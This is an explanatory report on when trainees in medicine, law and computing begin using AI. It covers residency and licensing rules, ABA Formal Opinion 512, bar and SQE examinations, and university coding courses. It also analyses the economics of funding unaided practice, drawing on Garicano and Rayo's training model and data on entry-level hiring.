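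Canada's Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons has gone further in dividing training into stages. Since 2017 it has been moving specialties to a four-stage system, from a short introduction to preparation for independent practice, and each stage has its own EPAs. Queen's University in Ontario moved all its specialty programmes to this kind of training at once in 2017.

Queen's University could vary its rules on AI by stage of training, but its *Position Statement and Guiding Principles for the Responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies equally to residents at every stage. The university requires human oversight, asks supervisors to ensure that AI does not bypass safety checks, and holds trainees accountable for decisions that AI informs. It says these principles are in line with guidance from the Royal College, the family physicians' college and Ontario's medical regulator.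 The principles protect patients from unsupervised AI, but they do not require residents to diagnose any patients without AI.

### Medical licensing examinations

Medicine reliably tests people without AI only in its licensing examinations. American doctors take a three-part examination, the USMLE, in supervised test centres. British medical students graduating in or after the 2024–25 academic year must pass the Medical Licensing Assessment, which includes a written test of applied knowledge and a practical test of clinical skills.

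Passing these examinations shows that a doctor has learned a good deal, but the examinations test only part of foundational judgment. Most of the USMLE consists of multiple-choice questions. When a question lists a torn aorta among five options, the candidate only has to recognise it as the answer, whereas a resident on the ward has to think of it. The last part also includes simulated patients, for whom candidates must order tests and treatments without a list of suggestions. In 2021 the organisers permanently dropped the part in which candidates examined actors playing patients. Britain's practical test still checks whether candidates can examine a patient.

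The timing of licensing exams also limits what they can measure. American residents usually sit the last part of the USMLE early in residency, so it cannot measure how several more years of using AI affect their reasoning. British doctors must renew their licence every five years, but renewal relies on annual appraisals and feedback from patients and colleagues, with no routine unaided test.

### The ethics and accreditation rules for American lawyers

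American lawyers can lose their licences for breaking their state's rules of professional conduct, which most states base on the American Bar Association's model rules. In Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the association explained how the model rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but the rules it interprets are binding in states that have adopted them.

Under the opinion, lawyers must understand what an AI tool can and cannot do, and check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. Managers must set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors must make sure that junior lawyers follow them and are trained in the tools. It includes no duty to make sure that juniors can do the work without AI. The association thought it conceivable that lawyers would eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently, which would make it harder for a firm to keep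 the tools from its juniors.

Courts enforce lawyers' duty to check AI output regardless of experience. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT had practised for about 30 years, but experience alone was not enough to make that lawyer check its output. The case supports training in the use of AI as well as practice without it.

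The American Bar Association also accredits law schools. Under its 2025–26 standards, students must complete a supervised writing project in the first year, another later, and at least six credits of practical work, such as a legal clinic. The standards therefore already set the order of some parts of legal training, but they do not specify whether students may write the first-year project with AI. An accreditor could protect unaided writing by adding a condition to this requirement.

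With no national rule, law schools have set different policies. Schwarcz, who ran the Minnesota trial, keeps AI out of first-year classes and exams. Case Western Reserve University's law school announced in 2025 that all first-year students would have to earn a certificate in legal AI. The two policies are largely compatible, because a first-year student can spend a few days learning how AI invents cases and the rest of the year reading cases without it.

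In a 2024 survey by the American Bar Association's task force on AI, 55% of the responding law schools had courses dedicated to AI, and 83% gave students some opportunity to learn to use it. Only 29 of nearly 200 accredited schools replied, and those that taught AI were probably more likely to do so.

### The bar examination and the English alternative

Most American law graduates must pass a state bar examination before they can practise, and they sit it in a supervised room without AI. In July 2026 the first states began switching to a redesigned version, the NextGen bar exam. It takes nine hours over a day and a half instead of twelve hours over two days. It tests less memorised law and more practical skills, including legal research, advising clients and negotiation. For some tasks, candidates get a file of legal sources and have to work out how those sources apply.

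The redesign makes the examination a better test of foundational judgment. A candidate who must pick out the useful sources and apply them to a client's problem is doing much the same task as the Minnesota students did in their second memo. The results should therefore better show whether AI-assisted study has left graduates able to reason alone. But graduates take the exam before they start work, so a junior who passes in July and drafts everything with AI from September faces no further unaided test.

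Since 2024, Oregon has also let law graduates qualify through supervised practice instead of the bar exam. They work for 675 hours under a lawyer and submit a portfolio, which examiners grade. The portfolio must include at least eight pieces of written work and evidence of interviewing clients and negotiating. This measures real legal work over a longer period than any exam, but it is much harder to keep AI out of an office than out of an exam hall. The client interviews and negotiations may become the most trustworthy part of the portfolio, because candidates have to respond on the spot.

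Since 2021, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) in England and Wales has required most new entrants to pass the Solicitors Qualifying Examination. Candidates take both stages without AI. The first has 360 multiple-choice questions, and the second has 16 exercises, such as interviewing a client, drafting a document and arguing before a judge.

Would-be solicitors also need two years of work experience, but the SRA does not ask anyone to judge how well they did the work. A solicitor confirms only that the candidate had the opportunity to develop some of the required skills, whereas a hospital supervisor decides whether a resident can be trusted with the next patient. Would-be solicitors can do the work before, during or after their exams. A candidate who drafted with AI for two years before taking the second stage would at least have to show afterwards that they could draft without it,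 but a candidate who did the work after the exams would not.

### Computing courses before and after AI

Programmers need no general licence, so universities and employers make nearly all the decisions about when to introduce AI assistance. American engineering boards offered a professional examination in software engineering from 2013 but discontinued it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

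The main international guidance is *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It recommends what an undergraduate degree should cover, which universities do not have to follow, and discusses how generative AI may affect each part. Alenezi notes that the latest curriculum guidelines make AI a core area of knowledge but do not specify the skills needed to direct AI agents, verify their work and take responsibility for it. A department that followed the guidelines closely would still have to decide when students should start using coding agents.

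Northwestern University's computer science department put a course on AI tools after its course on data structures and algorithms. In *Bridging the Skills Gap*, Bardach and Murrah (2026) describe the ten-week course, which one of them experienced as the instructor and the other as a graduate student. They recommend that students spend their first two years on foundations before taking up AI tools, at least until someone finds a good way to combine the two.

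The 28 students worked in pairs, using AI to build a basic version of the social network X. They could use AI for all of the code, but not for the documents explaining their design and why they had rejected the alternatives. The instructor also questioned them about their choices in class. The course therefore let students delegate the typing but not the decisions, much as Hou and colleagues' programming tutor does.

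On a seven-point scale, students gave the course an average of 6.3 for value and 6.1 for effectiveness, and 27 of the 28 reported more confidence in using AI for real development. But Bardach and Murrah measured only opinions. They had no comparison group and did not test what students could build or repair without AI. Because AI often makes learners overconfident, the students' increased confidence is weak evidence that their skills improved.

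The complaints may be more informative than the ratings. One student concluded that language models help only with code you already know how to write, and that someone who had never built a complete web application got little help from them. Another found it hard to keep up without "cutting corners with an LLM". These comments come from only two people, but they suggest that even advanced students needed more foundation than the course required.

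Other universities start earlier. In 2023 the University of California San Diego taught an introductory programming course in which students used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, from the start. Leo Porter, who taught the course, had written a textbook for this approach with Daniel Zingaro of the University of Toronto. They spend less time on the exact wording of code and more on reading it, testing it and breaking large problems into smaller ones. Kazemitabaar and colleagues' trial with children gives this approach some support, though those children also had to modify every program by hand.

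Harvard's introductory computer science course, CS50, has forbidden students to use ChatGPT and Copilot on their assignments but given them its own assistant, which the staff designed to lead students towards an answer without supplying it. Of the three arrangements, this one best fits the trial evidence on answers and hints, though it relies on students' honesty.

### Employers' rules for junior developers

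Once programmers start work, their employer decides what they may do. Code review resembles entrustment, except that reviewers usually judge the change rather than the programmer. A reviewer who approves a junior programmer's hundredth change knows that the code works, but may not know whether the junior could have written it without help.

Google has used a certification called readability, which is closer to entrustment. According to *Software Engineering at Google*, a 2020 book by the company's engineers, an engineer earns it in a particular programming language by submitting a series of changes to experienced reviewers, who judge whether the engineer writes clear code and follows the company's practices. Every change needs approval from someone who holds the certification, so an engineer without it cannot add code to the shared program alone.

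The scheme dates from before coding agents, which can now produce code that follows a company's style. Reviewers would learn more by asking the junior to explain a change or repair a fault planted in the code, as in the explanation gate and its follow-up test. A small firm could do this in half an hour a month. No industry body exists to require it, and a junior who moves to another company takes along no record of having passed.

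### Who decides, and what they measure

| Training | Who decides that a trainee is ready | Is readiness tested without AI? | What anyone tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| American residency | Programme director, advised by a committee | In examinations, but not necessarily on the ward | Milestones, examination and certification results |
| British medical training | Annual review panel | In examinations, but not necessarily at work | Examination results and yearly progress |
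| American law | State bar examiners | Yes, before practice begins | Pass rates |
| Law in England and Wales | The SRA, mainly through its examination | Yes, but not during work experience | Pass rates |
| Computing | University, then employer | It varies | No shared measure |

In medicine, the people who supervise a trainee over several years decide when the trainee may use AI, so they can adjust its use for each resident and each kind of case. However, the work they observe may itself have been done with AI. Law relies on an examination taken without AI, but a single examination cannot track how a junior develops afterwards. Hospitals could add a few short, supervised tests a year without AI, and law firms could decide, task by task, what a junior may do alone, as hospitals already do.

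None of these bodies appears to measure whether when trainees start using AI affects how well they later work without it. Pass rates alone will not show this. The American Bar Association expects at least 75% of a law school's graduates who sit a bar exam to pass within two years, so it would notice if a school's results collapsed. But if the new exam, a change in admissions and a new AI policy all arrived in the same year, nobody could tell which was responsible.

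Residency programmes are in the best position to find out when to introduce AI. Many residents take a yearly in-training examination in their specialty, and ACGME's draft guidance lists the results among the data that programmes may use to evaluate themselves. OHSU's policy allows some programmes to delay AI while others do not. If several hospitals with such policies randomly assigned first-year residents to get a diagnostic AI either immediately or a year later, they could compare the two groups' scores on examinations the residents already take. Because these examinations are mostly multiple choice, the hospitals would also need a few cases in which residents wrote the list of diagnoses themselves.

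## Who pays for practice without AI

A law firm could know the best order of training and still not follow it, because somebody has to pay for the time juniors spend practicing without AI. Juniors used to cover much of that cost by doing routine work. If AI does that work faster, each hour a junior works unaided becomes an expense for the firm, the client or the junior.

### How trainees paid for their teaching

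The economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s why employers hesitate to teach skills that other employers can also use. Once trained, an employee can leave for a rival, which gets the skill without having paid for it. Few trainees have the money to pay for the training upfront, so they pay for it by accepting wages below the value of their work.

*Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2017) traces this bargain from medieval guilds to modern hospitals. Adam Smith thought the seven-year apprenticeships of the industrial revolution were too long, and observed that people who could not give a master money gave time instead. In a 1992 study the paper cites, surgical residents spent about 98 hours a week in the hospital, including about 20 on menial tasks.

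Law firms charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, according to *The AI Becker problem*, a Silicon Continent post by the economist Luis Garicano. The fee covers the junior's salary and some of their training.

Routine work gave juniors practice and paid for their training. When AI takes over a task that teaches nothing, such as reading the thousandth document in a review, it can still remove the income that paid for training in other tasks.

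### Garicano and Rayo's model

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) worked out when the bargain survives. Their result depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which compares the output of a fully trained graduate with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI.

A simplified version shows where the result comes from. Let *H* be what the graduate produces in a year with AI's help, and *m* what the novice produces, both minus basic living costs. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which the firm and the trainee discount future income, and *T* the length of training in years. The trainee has no savings, earns only enough to cover living costs during training, and can leave at any time.

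A trainee who leaves early earns only what their present knowledge is worth, while one who stays will eventually earn *H*. To keep the trainee, the firm releases knowledge gradually, so that leaving is never better than staying. With *t* years left, the trainee's output is then *H*e^(−*rt*). Added up over the whole of training and discounted to the first day, the trainee's work is worth

*T* × *H* × e^(−*rT*)

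to the firm. This is greatest when *T* = 1/*r*, and the trainee then starts with an output of *H*/e, where e is about 2.72. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, had called this the "1/e rule" before they added AI to the model.

With AI, a trainee's starting point must be at least *m*, because AI can do work below that level almost free. If *H*/*m* is above e, the firm's preferred starting point is already higher than *m*, and training remains at least as profitable as it was before AI. If the ratio is lower, the trainee has to start at *m*, which shortens training to ln(*H*/*m*)/*r* years and makes the trainee's work worth (*m*/*r*) × ln(*H*/*m*).

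The numbers below are invented, with *r* set at 20%.

| Situation | Novice who just beats the AI (*m*) | Graduate (*H*) | Ratio | Length of training | Value of trainee's work to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | $300,000 | – | 5 years | $552,000 |
| AI mostly helps experts | $100,000 | $400,000 | 4.0 | 5 years | $736,000 |
| AI does much junior work | $200,000 | $300,000 | 1.5 | 2 years | $405,000 |
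| AI nearly matches experts | $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 11 months | $228,000 |

Suppose that recruiting and teaching a junior costs the firm $300,000. The firm would still hire a junior in the third situation, even though the ratio is below e, but not in the fourth. A ratio above e guarantees that training is as profitable as before, while a lower ratio only puts training at risk.

In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the outcome as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling. Nobody knows which is rising faster. Garicano told the research group Epoch AI that the ratio had not been measured in any profession, and agreed that improvements in AI could soon make an estimate out of date.

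The model also assumes that a senior can hand over knowledge instantly, so firms prolong training only to get more work from trainees. If that were true, trainees would learn just as much in two years as in five and would avoid three years of low pay. But if judgment comes from handling many cases, a firm that can afford only two years of training may produce lawyers who have not handled enough of them.

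The model also omits the cost of unaided hours. Suppose a memo takes a junior six hours alone and two with AI, and the client will pay for two. At $400 an hour, the other four hours cost the firm $1,600 if the junior could have spent them on other paying work. In a quiet week, those hours cost the firm almost nothing, so firms could schedule much of their juniors' unaided practice for quiet periods.

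Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies the loss to the whole economy. In the model, novices learn by working near experts, and employers automate more entry-level work than is good for society. Ide estimates that automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower the annual growth of American output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by about 0.35. At 30%, the slower growth would cancel out a one-time productivity gain of 7% from AI within 20 years. Ide presents these estimates as rough illustrations, not forecasts. They exclude any help that AI gives to innovation and are based on the assumption that firms use AI only to replace juniors.

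### Residents who watched the robot

Trainees can also lose opportunities to practice while keeping their jobs. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, observed this in operating rooms during two years of comparing robotic with traditional surgery at five hospitals. Beane also interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 other hospitals, and published the results in 2019 as *Shadow Learning*.

In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs a resident's help. The resident holds tissue aside, then stitches, then performs larger parts of the operation as the surgeon's trust grows. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments directly from a console. The robot makes no decisions, so this is not AI. The surgeon no longer needs the resident's help, and letting a resident take the controls makes the operation slower and riskier. Many residents therefore spent most of the operation watching,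 and finished training with a licence to use the robot but little skill with it.

A minority did become competent, through what Beane called shadow learning, which their hospitals did not officially approve. They specialised in robotic surgery early and got less general training as a result. They rehearsed for long hours with simulators and videos of operations, and sought out cases in which they could operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision.

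The study shows how a tool can reduce practice without anyone deciding to reduce it. Each surgeon had good reasons to keep the controls that day. The study is weaker evidence about which ways of learning work, because the residents who sought out extra practice may have been the most talented or determined ones. Their methods also exposed patients to the risk of undersupervised operations and left other residents with fewer cases. A hospital could offer the rehearsal to everyone, but it should not copy their other methods.

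### Entry-level hiring

The best data on whether firms are employing fewer juniors come from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month through June 2026. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% from November 2022, while it grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

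Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to complement their own work. Garicano and Rayo's model would predict both findings if the floor were rising faster than the ceiling for many juniors.

The decline may have causes other than AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists attributed the original findings, published in August 2025, to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap persists when they control for exposure to interest rates and kept widening long after rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when they control for the education an occupation requires, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues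 call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry, reports an apparent slowdown in young people's employment but concludes that it is too early to determine AI's total effect. It adds that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

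All of these studies count jobs, which doesn't show how much juniors learn. A firm could hire half as many juniors and teach each of them better, or hire as many as before and have them mostly forward AI drafts. A March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, reported by McKinsey Quarterly, comes closer to measuring practice. Nearly three times as many respondents expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected a decrease. Yet a third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic tasks from which juniors learn. These are managers' impressions, but they suggest that hiring could recover without juniors regaining that practice.

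### Ways to pay for unaided work

Simulation lets trainees practice without doing live work for paying clients. Airlines already fund it because regulators require it, and a law firm could have juniors work through closed files whose outcomes it knows. Simulation removes the risk to clients but only part of the cost, because the firm would still have to pay for the junior's time and for a senior to discuss the result.

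Protected hours without AI are simpler to arrange, but a firm that introduces them alone may lose business to one that does not. Jen Leonard, who hosts the American Arbitration Association's podcast, raised the worry that juniors will have no work if firms cannot bill for the time juniors spend learning. In the same interview, Schwarcz, who ran the Minnesota trial, said that many law firms do not care about their lawyers' long-term development. A requirement from an accreditor or licensing body would at least put the same cost on every competitor. Oregon Health & Science University's policy permits restricting AI in residency to allow unaided work, but this is not evidence that residents learn more.

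Subsidies have a longer history, and they show that governments can share the cost of general training on a large scale. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, pays teaching hospitals billions of dollars a year towards residency, so medical training in America depends less than legal training on what trainees can earn. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. Neither scheme was designed to fund practice without AI. A subsidy for that practice would reward attendance rather than learning if it were paid by the hour. Paying part of it only after trainees pass a delayed test without AI would give employers a reason to make the hours useful.

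Longer contracts would let a firm recover its costs after training. Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for an extended period afterwards. Garicano told Epoch AI that such deals are rare because people cannot offer themselves as security for a loan, and someone who owes a share of future earnings has less reason to work hard. Professional football is an exception, since a club that trains a player can collect a fee when the player moves.

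In 2017 the economists Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks studied a milder contract at an American trucking company, which trained new drivers and charged those who quit too soon. The contracts significantly reduced quitting and made training more profitable for the company, but Hoffman and Burks estimated that they left the drivers worse off. A junior lawyer bound for five years could likewise end up paying for poor teaching, so such contracts would need to specify what the firm must teach.

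Clients could agree to slower work, perhaps at a lower rate, to secure a supply of competent lawyers later, but past experience is discouraging. In a 2011 survey for the Wall Street Journal, more than a fifth of 366 corporate legal departments were refusing to pay for first- or second-year lawyers on at least some matters, long before AI could do the work. Each client also has a reason to let others pay, since the lawyer it helps to train may later work for someone else. Employers face the same problem, which would be eased by the training consortia that Silicon Continent suggests, in which competing firms share both the costs and the trained people. Hospitals have less scope to ask for this kind of consent, because they should not ask patients to accept a worse diagnosis for the sake of a resident's education.

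Employers could also rebuild entry-level jobs around correcting AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes such a career in call centres. Workers start by handling calls, move on to resolving the ones that go wrong, and later judge quality, design the AI's conversations and supervise operations. The great advantage is that juniors' work is worth their pay from the start. However, the paper leaves open whether firms will invest in such careers or hire fewer juniors. The trials on checking AI also give reason to doubt that beginners can learn mainly by correcting it, unless they first get some practice at producing the work.

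### Could AI make training cheap enough?

AI may also reduce the cost of teaching. In the invented example, the firm stopped hiring when AI nearly matched its experts, because training cost $300,000 and a trainee's work was worth only $228,000. If an AI tutor took over enough of the seniors' teaching to cut the cost of training to $200,000, hiring would be profitable again.

There is some evidence that AI-guided training can build workers' own skills. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied a company that gave call-centre workers AI feedback on their performance to guide their training. The company introduced the tool to workers at different times, so the study could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The training cut the time spent on each call by 10%, with larger gains for newer workers, and customers were slightly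 more satisfied. The AI did not answer the calls, so the gain probably reflects the workers' own skill. AI tutors have also taught medical students simulated surgery about as well as human instructors did, at least within a single session.

But handling a call is quicker to learn and easier to score than advising a client, and good feedback on legal judgment may still need a partner's time. A tutor also doesn't stop the value of the trainee's own work from falling. In the model, that value falls towards zero as *m* approaches *H*, so a firm that has to pay anything for teaching will eventually stop.

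Ide finds a similar limit for AI that gives qualified people expert advice. This advice can partly make up for what they failed to learn as novices, but expecting to have it later can weaken novices' reasons to learn. Cheap tutoring is therefore most likely to preserve training where experts still add a lot to what AI can do alone, and where employers or licensing bodies test people without AI.
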